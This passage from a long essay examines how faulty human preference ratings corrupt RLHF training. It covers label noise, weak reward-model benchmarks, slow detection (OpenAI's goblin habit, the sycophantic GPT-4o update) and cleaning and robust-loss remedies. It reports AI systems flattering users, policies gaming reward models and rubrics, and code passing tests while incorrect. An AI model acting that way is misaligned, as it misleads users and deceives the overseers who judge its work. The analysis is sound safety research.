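| Qwen 3 1.7B, summaries | 81.3% → 76.2% → 63.3% | 73.9% → 65.4% → 54.5% |

Flipping 20% of labels lowered the win rate by 2 to 9 percentage points, and flipping 40% lowered it by 10 to 20. The original data already contained errors, so the total share of wrong labels was higher than the share flipped. If 25% of the labels were already wrong, flipping 40% at random would leave 45% wrong, and the reward model would have very little to learn from. That may be why Qwen's selected dialogue answers lost to its ordinary ones.

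Noise at this level may not be unusual. Wang, Liu and colleagues cite *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), by Gao, Alon and Metzler, for the estimate that 20% to 40% of real preference pairs are noisy. Such estimates are shaky, but if this one is roughly right, random error does substantial harm, especially to small models and to the learning of subtle distinctions.

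These experiments flipped labels regardless of the answers' content, so they can't show how a shared bias affects training. Aouad and colleagues' results have the same limit. Their gains kept growing with more data even when noise had changed 33.6% of the labels, but that noise was random and mostly affected close comparisons.

The KL penalty, the other reason to expect training to be robust, limits the policy's total movement, but a complete change of advice on one question can be a small movement. Raising the share of reassuring answers from 50% to 95% is a KL divergence of 0.5, about as much as picking the best of three or four answers. With β at 0.1, the penalty for this change is 0.05 points, while the average score rises by 0.14.

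The penalty also didn't make over-optimisation less harmful in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Policies at the same distance from the starting model had the same gold score with or without it. Its effect was therefore much like stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. Either method helps if it stops the policy before the gold score peaks, but developers without a gold score don't know where the peak is.

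The penalty does protect answers to questions that the starting model almost always gets right. If that model gives the reassurance once in 1,000 answers, the raters' bias toward it raises this to about once in 50 with β at 0.1. The penalty protects much less on questions where the starting model was undecided, and raters often find those questions hard too.

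## Why an error can go unnoticed for months

Suppose the policy now gives the false reassurance about ibuprofen in 95% of its answers to people on warfarin. Even though developers test the model before release and people use it every day afterwards, it may take a long time for anyone to connect the bad advice with the ratings behind it. Detection delay is the time between an error entering the training data and someone identifying its cause. It includes the time it takes to notice that the model behaves badly and then the time it takes to find out why.

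Developers could take a long time to notice an error in the ratings, for four reasons. They collect ratings well before they release the model that learns from them. They test reward models on ratings from the same people, which can contain the same errors. They judge finished models largely by averages, which can hide a rare fault. They also merge many changes into one update, so any of those changes could have caused a fault.

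### Old labels in new models

Collecting ratings can be slow. In *Surge* (2020), a post announcing his ratings company, Edwin Chen complained of waiting three months for an outside supplier to label 10,000 texts. He was selling a faster service, though, and the contracts Lambert describes now take about six weeks, with weekly deliveries.

Reusing preference data causes a much longer lag. Preference pairs are expensive and reusable, so people keep training on them. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained reward models partly on two preference datasets from 2024 and one from 2025. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran their experiments with flipped labels on dialogues that Anthropic's raters had judged by 2022.

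An old label is as easy to inspect as a new one, but by the time someone finds an error in it, several models may have learned from the mislabeled pair, and the rater who could explain the choice has probably left. Training a large model also takes time, and a correction that arrives after training has begun may come too late for that model.

### Test pairs with the same bias

Developers usually hold back some preference pairs from training and check whether the reward model predicts which answers the raters chose. This exposes a reward model that has learned the raters' preferences poorly, but not a bias that most raters share, because the same people judged both the training pairs and the held-back pairs.

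In the warfarin example, 57% of raters chose the reassurance. A reward model that scores the reassurance higher agrees with 57% of the held-out choices, while one that correctly scores the warning higher agrees with 43%. A developer who picks the model with the higher held-out accuracy will pick the wrong one. Having five raters vote on each test pair would widen the gap to about 63% against 37%.

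A better test would have right answers that don't depend on raters' preferences. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is one such test, built from 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them written by real users. On most prompts, a reward model has to score one good answer above three bad ones, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Programs checked whether answers followed exact instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u", and people checked the mathematics by hand. For factuality, two language models had to agree on whether an answer was accurate, and some of the inaccurate answers came from a model told to make subtle errors.

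Reward models scored about 20 points lower on this test than on the original RewardBench. The model with the highest average score still chose a false answer on 15% of the factual prompts. The two judging models may have shared some misconceptions, but the raters who supplied the training data may have had different ones.

### What a reward-model test predicts

Errors could be noticed sooner if a good score on such a test predicted that training would go well. Malik and colleagues checked whether benchmark scores predict results in two uses of a reward model. In the first, 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 answers written by one language model. Their benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the answers they picked.

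For the second, they trained a policy with PPO against 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a DPO model trained on the same preferences averaged 60.3. Weak reward models tended to produce weaker policies, but reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the policy to about the level of the DPO model. Benchmark scores no longer predicted the policy's performance when the reward model had been built from a different starting model than the policy, or had learned from different prompts. In those cases, some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary for successful RLHF but not sufficient.

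Other researchers have found similar gaps. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the best reward models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results after training. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), scores on that benchmark generally tracked reward model quality, but how easily the policy could exploit a reward model mattered more. The policy raised its score by writing longer answers when trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, but answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the difference between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy it produces, and claims that its own test predicts the policy's quality better than others do.

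The clearest example comes from Lai and colleagues. They compared two generative reward models, which explain their reasons before naming the better answer:

| Test | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, right choices | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| HelpSteer3, right choices | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| RewardBench 2, right choices with unsound reasons | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| HelpSteer3, right choices with unsound reasons | 40.0% | 59.0% |

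Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B are nearly identical when judged only by their choices. The researchers then used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and following instructions, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse. The reward rose steadily in both runs, so anyone who watched only the reward would have missed the decline.

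Lai and colleagues blame the unsound reasons. In their illustration, a user says that a presentation went terribly. The reward model correctly prefers a sympathetic answer to a clinical one, but only because the sympathetic one has bullet points. A policy trained on such judgments could learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy. Their later experiments support this explanation. Policies did better when their reward models had been trained to give sound reasons as well as right choices than when the reward models had learned from right choices alone. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the reference reasons and decided which reasons were unsound, though the researchers checked its verdicts against those of human annotators.

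Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, offer a more general explanation. A benchmark counts every wrongly ordered pair equally, although some mistakes hardly affect training and a few even help. In their simplified mathematical model, training raises an answer's logit, the number from which the policy calculates its probability, at a rate of

probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward)

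Suppose a warning that also suggests a safer painkiller earns a reward of 1, a bare refusal earns 0.8, and everything else, including false reassurance, earns −1. If the policy starts out giving the full warning 1% of the time and the refusal 40% of the time, the average reward is −0.26. Training then pushes the policy toward the refusal about 34 times as strongly as toward the full warning, because the policy writes the refusal so much more often, and it can get stuck on refusals for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly gave the refusal −1, the policy would go straight to the full warning, but the reward model would score lower on a benchmark for failing to rank the refusal above false reassurance.

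A wrong score makes little difference when the policy almost never writes the answer being scored. The harmful mistake is giving a high score to a bad answer the policy already writes often.

Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the language model's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. The researchers then stopped counting mistakes in which every worse answer still scored below the language model's average. With this change, accuracy usually predicted improvement better, but the correlation remained below 0.4. They measured true quality with another reward model, so the exact numbers may not hold for human judgments.

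Developers therefore can't rely on a quick test of the reward model to find an error before they train the policy. They have to train the policy and examine its answers.

### A rare fault in a large average

Tests of the policy can also miss an error that affects only a few questions. For example, a medical test might have 1,000 questions, five of them about drugs that interact with warfarin. The old model answers 900 correctly, including those five. If the new model gets all five wrong and is otherwise unchanged, the score falls from 90% to 89.5%. Chance alone can easily move a score by that much on a test of this size. If the update also corrects ten answers about other subjects, the score rises to 90.5%.

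Counting one particular fault is more sensitive than watching the average, but rare faults take many answers to measure. If a habit appears in a share p₁ of the old model's answers and p₂ of the new model's, the number of answers needed from each model is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. Suppose a habit rises from 0.2% to 0.55% of answers. By the formula, the developers would need about 4,800 answers from each model to detect the rise. With 500 from each, they would expect one case from the old model and about three from the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the habit rose by the same proportion from 20% to 55%, they would need only 26 answers from each.

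A program can count how often a word appears in 9,600 answers almost instantly, but a person who took three minutes to judge whether each answer contains dangerous advice would need 480 hours.

The calculation also works only if the developers know which habit to count. If they search 10,000 words for any whose use has changed, a 5% false-alarm rate will produce about 500 false alarms. A threshold strict enough to make even one false alarm unlikely raises the number of answers needed from 4,800 to about 17,800 per model. That is practical for words, but a similar search for errors would need a complete list of the ways an answer can be wrong, which nobody has.

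### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes ChatGPT's rare habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, which the company took months to explain. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

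A rise of 175% means 2.75 times as many, the same proportion as in the calculation above, which used invented rates because OpenAI gives no absolute figures. OpenAI could search all of ChatGPT's traffic, so it had plenty of answers to count. It found the increase soon after the launch, but only because one employee had suggested searching for the word "goblin", and the number of goblins did not seem alarming.

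With GPT-5.4, the creatures became much more common, and OpenAI investigated again. It found them concentrated in answers to users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent in them as in other responses. If 0.55% of all answers contained the word, it would have appeared in about 15% of Nerdy answers and fewer than 0.2% of the rest. A test of Nerdy answers alone could then have detected a 175% rise with about 160 answers per model instead of 4,800.

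The concentration was a clue to the cause. OpenAI used Codex, its coding model, to compare answers that the model being trained had written for the same tasks, some with the creature words and some without. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the answers with creature words.

OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model was using the Nerdy personality. But as the words became more common there, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without that personality. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly because developers reuse a model's answers as examples for later training. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and a further search found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

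OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4 had, although it never had a Nerdy personality. Employees noticed as soon as they tested the model in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the habit.

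OpenAI doesn't say exactly when it found the cause. If it had found the cause by the time it retired the personality, about four months had passed since the first count. The full delay in detecting the error was longer, because the reward was already in effect before November.

The company also doesn't say whether human ratings shaped the Nerdy reward, so this isn't a proven case of bad preference data. But the reward error spread as a rating error would, from the reward to the policy, then through the policy's answers into the next model's training data. The words were mostly harmless, which probably slowed the investigation. A similar rise in dangerous medical advice would have received more attention if someone had counted it.

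### Several changes in one update

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 was public for a much shorter time. According to OpenAI, the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it was clear something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Lambert estimates that the episode lasted about three and a half days.

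Yet the model had already passed every formal check despite the fault. OpenAI had tested its mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and safety, and the results generally looked good. A small number of users had also tried the model and seemed to like it. Lambert estimates that such a process yields hundreds of signals. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's *Model Spec* discourages it.

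The trial with users had a bias in common with the training, as held-out preference pairs also can. OpenAI judges these trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added the same kind of feedback as a reward. A model that learned to flatter users would therefore do well in both the training and the trial.

The best warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They didn't identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision. Lambert thinks most researchers would find this choice difficult because they are trained to trust measurements over impressions. He also suggests that because many people at leading laboratories use special prompts or model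 versions, they may miss problems that ordinary users see.

Finding the cause was harder than noticing the fault. OpenAI develops and tests many small changes separately, then combines them. This update included changes to memory, data freshness and the use of user feedback, among others. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy when they were combined.

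An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward puts flattery 0.6 points behind honesty, and three changes each make flattery more attractive, by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 points. With β at 0.1 and equal starting odds, the exponential formula gives these results:

| Changes included | Flattery's lead | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.6 | 0.2% |
| The 0.3-point change alone | −0.3 | 5% |
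| Either 0.2-point change alone | −0.4 | 2% |
| All three | +0.1 | 73% |
| All except the 0.3-point change | −0.2 | 12% |
| All except one 0.2-point change | −0.1 | 27% |

If three changes produce strong flattery only in combination, a developer who tests them one at a time will see little of it. Removing any one of them from the finished model will sharply reduce flattery, so all three will look responsible. Testing every combination takes eight models for three changes and 1,024 for ten.

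OpenAI published its explanation on 2 May, a week after the rollout, without singling out one change. It could protect users without a complete explanation by restoring the old version. If several earlier versions had also had the fault, OpenAI would have had no good version to restore.

Lambert considers the model's sycophancy an ordinary error in training and evaluation, in which the training became more complicated faster than the tests did. He disagrees with some people in the field who suspected OpenAI of making the model sycophantic on purpose to keep users engaged. OpenAI's account supports his view, although it comes from the company that made the mistake.

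Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and said that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even if the evidence was only qualitative. It also planned to let some volunteers try new models early. A sycophancy test will catch the next sycophantic model, but not a habit that nobody has identified, such as the mentions of goblins that spread through ChatGPT's answers about six months later.

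### A regression lasting up to a year

The published notes to a podcast interview, Unsupervised Learning's *CEO of Surge AI Edwin Chen on Why Frontier Labs Are Diverging* (2025), describe a much longer delay. According to the notes, Chen says one leading laboratory's models got worse for 6 to 12 months "without anyone knowing".

This is weak evidence. The notes summarise what Chen said and don't identify the laboratory, the models, the abilities that declined or the cause, so bad ratings may not have contributed to the decline. Chen also has a commercial interest in the claim, because Surge sells training data and evaluations, and a laboratory that fears an invisible decline has a reason to buy more of them. Lenny's Podcast's *The 100-person AI lab that became Anthropic and Google's secret weapon* puts Surge's revenue at more than $1 billion in a year.

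Still, the claim isn't absurd. In Lai and colleagues' experiment, a policy got much worse while its reward kept rising. They noticed because they regularly tested its abilities without using the reward model. In the interview notes, Chen calls tuning models for public voting sites "basically optimizing for clickbait". A laboratory that chose its models mainly by such votes could release several in a row, each more popular and less accurate than the last. Some users would probably notice, but scattered complaints are easy to dismiss when the main measurements are improving.

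### What makes the delay long or short

How quickly people notice a fault depends mostly on whether they can see it by reading an answer. Anyone can spot flattery or mentions of goblins, and GPT-4o's flattery was also common enough to draw complaints within days. False medical advice can look exactly like good advice to the person who receives it, as it did to the rater.

To notice an error, developers also need a measurement that doesn't share it. OpenAI's expert testers sensed a problem that didn't show up in the thumbs-up ratings, and Lai and colleagues' ability tests revealed a decline that wasn't visible in the reward. More ratings from the same people wouldn't have helped in either case. The measurement also has to separate the answers in which the fault is common from the rest. Counting mentions of goblins across all of ChatGPT showed that something had changed, but counting them for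 each personality pointed OpenAI towards the reward.

Finding the cause of a model's habit takes longer if developers cannot trace it to a particular reward, dataset or change. Methods for tracing it help only if someone has decided that the habit needs explaining. Waiting does more harm when releases are frequent, because each new model may already be learning from the last one's answers.

We can't infer from these cases how long an error usually goes unnoticed, because companies can only report the errors they have found. GPT-4o's sycophancy and the goblins may have been unusually easy to notice.

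The false reassurance about ibuprofen would probably stay hidden for much longer. Few people ask the question that prompts it, the answer reads well, and a user with a sore knee may give it a thumbs-up before she has taken a tablet. She has no reason to complain unless she bleeds, and even then her doctors will ask which drugs she took but may never learn that a chatbot recommended them.

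## Finding and repairing bad preference data

Developers can look for bad ratings while raters are still working, in the finished dataset, during training, or after the model has misbehaved. Early remedies take more human time, while later ones rely more on other models' judgments.

### Checking the raters

Screening raters mainly reduces mistakes that come from not knowing a subject, including those that most untrained raters share. A pharmacist, for example, is unlikely to be misled by the reassurance about ibuprofen. Wang, Zeng and colleagues report that raters had to take a course and pass preliminary assignments to join NVIDIA's first HelpSteer project. HelpSteer3 also required a relevant degree for science questions, software engineering experience for code, and fluency for other languages. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. But a test that rewards agreement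 with the researchers may also select people who share their tastes, and screening may not make raters more consistent. In Ouyang and colleagues' project, raters who hadn't taken the screening test agreed with each other slightly more often than those who had passed it.

A gold question is a rating task whose right answer the project's staff already know, mixed in with ordinary tasks so that raters can't recognise it. Suppose a rater sees 20 gold questions and must get at least 16 right to stay. Someone who clicks at random has a 0.6% chance of passing, and someone who is right 90% of the time has a 96% chance. But a rater who is right 80% of the time, which is respectable on hard questions, fails more than a third of the time. If one task in ten is a gold question, a tenth of the rating budget is spent on questions whose answers were already known.

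Easy gold questions catch careless raters but not a shared bias. To find a bias towards confident answers, the project needs some gold pairs in which the true answer sounds more confident and some in which it sounds less confident. In the earlier example, raters chose the warning 79% of the time when it was the confident answer and 43% when it wasn't. About 25 ratings of each kind would be enough to detect a gap that large, and they could come from many raters. The person who writes the gold answers still has to know the truth, because if they believe the false reassurance, the project will dismiss the raters who know better. Gold questions also can't settle matters of taste, and a rater who copies a chatbot will pass whenever the chatbot is right.

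Repeated ratings reduce random error but not a shared bias. They can also reveal real disagreement if developers keep the individual choices. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculated how many ratings are needed to estimate the share of people who prefer each answer in a pair. For a pair that splits 57 to 43, estimating that share to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 94 ratings. At three minutes a rating and $20 an hour, 33,000 such pairs would cost about $3.1 million. A reward model doesn't need that precision for every pair, because it also learns from similar ones. Three to five ratings per pair, as in HelpSteer3, are enough to identify many of the disputed pairs, which the project can send to an expert or use to find unclear lines in the rubric.

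Written justifications help reviewers. If a rater writes that the reassurance "answers the question directly and sounds professional", a reviewer can see that she probably never checked the interaction. A random sample gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate but easily misses a rare fault. If 50 of 33,000 pairs concern warfarin, a sample of 330 has only about a 40% chance of including one of them. Reviewing that sample would take 275 hours at McAleese and colleagues' fifty minutes per answer. Reviewing the medical pairs first would be a better use of a pharmacist's time.

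### Cleaning a finished dataset

Developers who already have a dataset can use other models to look for wrong labels. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 methods for cleaning preference data. In the most successful one, six public reward models with high RewardBench scores score both answers in every pair. If more than half of them score the rejected answer higher, the method flags the pair, and developers either drop it or flip its label. Other methods flag a pair only if all six models contradict the label, use GPT-4o as the only judge, or ignore the labels and keep only pairs with certain kinds of prompt.

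Yeh and Li cleaned four datasets and used DPO to train Llama 3 8B on each version. A reward model not used in the cleaning then scored the trained models' answers. The table gives the average scores, where higher is better.

| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Majority of six contradict the label: drop | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
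| Majority of six contradict the label: flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| All six contradict the label: drop | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| GPT-4o contradicts the label: drop | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o contradicts the label: flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Keep the 6,000 most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Of the 13 methods, only dropping the pairs that a majority contradicted raised the score on all four datasets. It also raised the score in 26 of 28 tests with other preference-training methods, and in 11 of 16 with other base models. With GPT-4o as the judge, the model trained on the cleaned data won or tied 65% to 77% of comparisons with the original. Because ties count, a model only as good as the original could also score well above 50%.

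Flipping the labels of flagged pairs usually did worse than dropping the pairs, because flipping helps only if the rater picked the wrong answer from a sound pair. Yeh and Li read 50 flagged and 50 unflagged pairs from HelpSteer2. Many flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data, so both answers tended to be generic or invented. Some flagged labels were correct, and flipping made them wrong.

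Better prompts seem to account for part of the gain, because the method in the last row of the table clearly improved the results on two of the datasets without using the labels. For methods that drop a fixed share of the data, Yeh and Li recommend dropping 20% to 30%, although the best-scoring share in their results varied from 10% to 40%.

Lin and colleagues instead drop pairs whose two answers get similar scores, whichever answer the rater chose. To test whether such pairs are less reliable, they had GPT-4 judge 512 of Anthropic's pairs 12 times each. GPT-4 agreed with the original labels less than half the time in the fifth of pairs with the smallest score gaps, and 83% of the time in the fifth with the largest. In the warfarin example, the gap is only 0.3 points, so this filter might drop the whole dispute. The reward model would then learn nothing about the interaction, which is better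 than learning to favor the reassurance.

Developers can also filter labels during training. Pan and colleagues compare each label with the reward model's scores for similar answers and leave out the least consistent labels. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained against the resulting reward model scored 0.745 on the safety test HarmBench and 0.268 on another test, FFT, compared with 0.727 and 0.217 for ordinary training. The best share of labels to leave out is roughly the share that are wrong, which developers seldom know.

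### Finding what raters have in common

Cleaning methods pick out individual pairs, but developers also need to find patterns across raters' choices. Sharma and colleagues looked for these patterns using 23 features chosen in advance. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), Movva, Milli and colleagues instead extract readable features from the dataset and use them to predict raters' choices. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) turns preference data into written principles. AI annotators evaluate these principles, and people can inspect them for bias. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes ways to express a preference model's inferences in plain language and edit them.

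These methods are good at finding biases that many raters share, because a shared bias helps predict the raters' choices. If a dataset yields the principle "choose the answer that sounds more certain", a person can spot the habit without reading thousands of pairs, but still has to decide whether it is a fault or a reasonable taste. A bias limited to answers about drug interactions could affect too few pairs to appear among the features.

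Removing a bias is harder than finding one. Balancing the data for length worked on one of Singhal and colleagues' datasets, but on another it left the reward model barely more accurate than guessing. Collecting new pairs in which the answers differ only in content would be safer but more expensive.

### Losses that assume some labels are wrong

Developers can also keep every pair and change the training loss. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that a known share f of labels has flipped at random, and use

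robust loss = [(1 − f) × loss for the label as given − f × loss for the label reversed] / (1 − 2f)

Suppose f is 20% and the model gives the truly better answer a 73% chance of being chosen. The ordinary loss is 0.31 if the label is correct and 1.31 if it is flipped. The robust loss is −0.02 for the correct label and 1.65 for the flipped one. With four labels in five correct, the robust loss averages 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss with no flipped labels. The correction removes the effect of random error on average, but it doesn't identify which labels are wrong. In the researchers' analysis, the upper limit on how far the policy falls short of the best one grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2f), which is 5 when 40% of labels are flipped.

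Nobody knows f for a real dataset, so developers have to guess it or try several values. Wang, Liu and colleagues propose a loss called unbiased DPO that needs only an upper limit on the flip rate. Ordinary training gives the most weight to pairs that most strongly contradict the model's current scores, and these are often mislabelled. The new loss gives those pairs almost no weight and puts most of it on pairs whose scores are close. The table gives win rates for Llama 3.2 3B in the flipping experiments described earlier.

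| Data and share of labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | Robust DPO | Unbiased DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogues, none | 85.4% | 88.0% | 90.8% |
| Dialogues, 40% | 69.8% | 84.4% | 85.6% |
| Summaries, none | 72.2% | 85.9% | 86.3% |
| Summaries, 40% | 56.1% | 77.3% | 77.2% |

Both corrections help a lot here, but when Yeh and Li used robust DPO on their four datasets without adding errors or cleaning the data, it scored lower than ordinary DPO on every one (4.24 against 6.00 on HH-RLHF, for example). The settings may explain the conflicting results, since Wang, Liu and colleagues searched for the best ones for each method and warn that a badly chosen flip rate can make robust DPO worse than ordinary DPO.

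Raters make more mistakes on some pairs than on others, so *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each pair's label is flipped. The estimate uses the answers' lengths, how predictable the text is to the model, and the gap between the model's scores for the two answers. If it exceeds 50%, training can treat the label as reversed. The method adds little computation. With 40% of labels flipped, a Llama 3.1 8B model trained this way ordered 78.9% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 65.0% for ordinary DPO and 64.0% for robust DPO.

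The test suited the method because the researchers chose which labels to flip with the same kind of formula that the method fits. When they trained a small model on UltraFeedback without adding flips, its win rate was no higher than with ordinary DPO (66.9% against 67.0%). The method's features also stay the same if the two answers swap places, so the method can learn that raters make more mistakes when two answers differ greatly in length, but not that raters favour the longer one.

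A shared bias can become worse under these losses. If developers assume a single flip rate f, the reward model learns

corrected share = (observed share − f) / (1 − 2f)

This correction restores an observed 74% to the true 90% if 20% of labels were flipped. But if 57% of raters chose the false reassurance because they share a bias, the same correction raises its share to 62%. With the KL penalty's β at 0.1 and equal starting odds, the policy then gives the reassurance about 99% of the time instead of 95%. If the assumed flip rate f is 40%, the corrected share is 85%. Wang, Liu and colleagues advise setting the limit high enough to cover all possible noise, which is sensible for random errors but would greatly enlarge an error caused by shared bias. An f of 40% would also turn a 57 to 43 disagreement between careful pharmacists into 85 to 15.

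### Tracing a fault back to its source

If the trained model already gives bad advice, developers can first check whether the reward favours the fault by scoring answers with and without it, as OpenAI did in its audit of the goblin mentions. If the reward model scores the false reassurance above the warning, they can retrain it several times, leaving out a different batch of ratings each time. The batch whose removal reverses the scores is the likely source. They can then correct or drop its labels and train the policy again.

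Retraining a reward model usually takes much less compute than retraining the policy. DPO has no separate reward model, so every test requires training a new policy. Developers can avoid some of this retraining with influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one example were missing from its training data. But a single pair among tens of thousands has little effect, so the estimate may be too uncertain to identify the rater responsible.

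Tracing works best for a bad rule or a bias concentrated in one group of raters. Random errors have no common source to find. Tracing can also fail if two batches contain the same bias. When developers remove one batch, the reward model may still learn the bias from the other, so neither batch appears to be the source. Tracing depends on records of who rated each pair, when, and under which version of the rubric. These records take very little effort to keep, but developers can't easily recreate them a year later.

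### Replacing the overall choice with a checklist

Developers can also stop asking which answer is better overall. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes training on criteria written for each prompt. A grader checks the policy's answer against each criterion, and the reward combines the results:

reward = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k

Each c records how well the answer meets a criterion, and each w is that criterion's weight. If the only criterion is that the answer matches a known solution, the sum becomes an ordinary verifiable reward. Rule-based safety rewards use a similar sum, but apply the same statements to many prompts.

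For the warfarin question, a pharmacist might weight a warning of serious bleeding at 0.5, advice against ibuprofen at 0.3 and a safer suggestion for the knee at 0.2. The curt answer earns at least 0.8 and the warm one no more than 0.2, however confident it sounds. The pharmacist's mistakes and biases now affect the scores instead of a rater's. Real disagreement disappears from the data because whoever writes the criteria settles it in advance. The method mainly requires expert time, since each kind of question needs its own list.

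*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a 2026 survey of such methods, reports one study in which combining verifiable rewards for problems with definite answers and rubric rewards for open-ended questions did better than using either alone. Another study used rubrics to penalise unsound steps in mathematical reasoning that a check of the final answer would have missed.

Policies can still exploit a checklist, much as Wen and colleagues' programming model learned to write incorrect programs that passed simple tests. A grader that explains its verdicts doesn't necessarily prevent this, since one such grader that Lai and colleagues tested still made the policy worse.

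The same thing could happen with warfarin. Suppose the criteria are that an answer mentions bleeding, recommends talking to a pharmacist and suggests another way to ease the pain. The policy could write, "Two tablets with food are fine. Bleeding is a rare risk, so mention it to your pharmacist next time, and try some ice." This answer meets all three criteria but is dangerous. A fourth criterion could forbid calling the combination safe, but someone has to think of it before the policy learns to give such answers, or notice the problem afterwards.

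### People or AI as raters

An AI grader is cheaper and faster than a person and doesn't get tired. It can also find errors that experienced contractors miss, as CriticGPT did in code. Some contractors already use chatbots secretly, so a project that pays for human judgment may be getting AI ratings anyway, without knowing which model produced them.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues argue for using human ratings. They note that GPT-4, which labelled some popular preference datasets, chose correctly only 86.0% of the time on RewardBench, well behind the best reward models trained on careful human ratings. Their reward model, trained on the human-rated dataset HelpSteer3, scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, two harder tests, about 10 percentage points above the best earlier results. They also argue that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would not still be hiring specialists if their own models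 could replace them. But the team was presenting HelpSteer3, and GPT-4 is a poor proxy for the AI graders available in 2026.

Consistency is also a weakness if the grader is wrong. Thousands of raters make different mistakes, some of which cancel out, while a single grader repeats the same mistakes in every pair. Switching from people to AI can therefore reduce random error but increase a bias, such as the preference for flattery that Bharadwaj and colleagues found in language models.

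A project can have an AI grader check every human choice and an expert judge the disagreements. If the grader and the human rater disagree on 20% of 33,000 pairs and the expert spends ten minutes on each, the expert's review takes 1,100 hours. The expert never sees the pairs where the rater and the grader made the same mistake.

### When the filter shares the raters' bias

The warfarin example shows how cleaning can do more harm than good. If most of the six reward models have learned the same bias as the raters, the cleaning will flag the 43% of labels that are correct and keep the 57% that are wrong. Whether developers drop or flip the flagged labels, every remaining label will favour the reassurance, and the reward model will be trained as if the raters had been unanimous.

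A committee protects against this only if its members make different mistakes. Suppose each of the six has a 30% chance of scoring the reassurance higher. If their errors are independent, at least four will do so about 7% of the time. If they were all trained on the same raters' judgments and make identical errors, all six will do so 30% of the time. Different teams often train reward models on judgments from some of the same raters. Wang, Zeng and colleagues mention two newer preference datasets, Skywork-Preference and INF-ORM-Preference, that combine existing ones, including HelpSteer2.

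Tests of cleaning methods could easily miss the damage. Yeh and Li measured success with another reward model and GPT-4o, which may share the committee's biases. GPT-4o's verdicts closely matched human ones on 50 examples, but people can share the bias too. Yeh and Li acknowledge that they can't count how many good labels a method throws away without knowing which labels are correct. Pan and colleagues assume that correct labels are more consistent than wrong ones, and concede that their method may work less well when errors look as systematic as real preferences.

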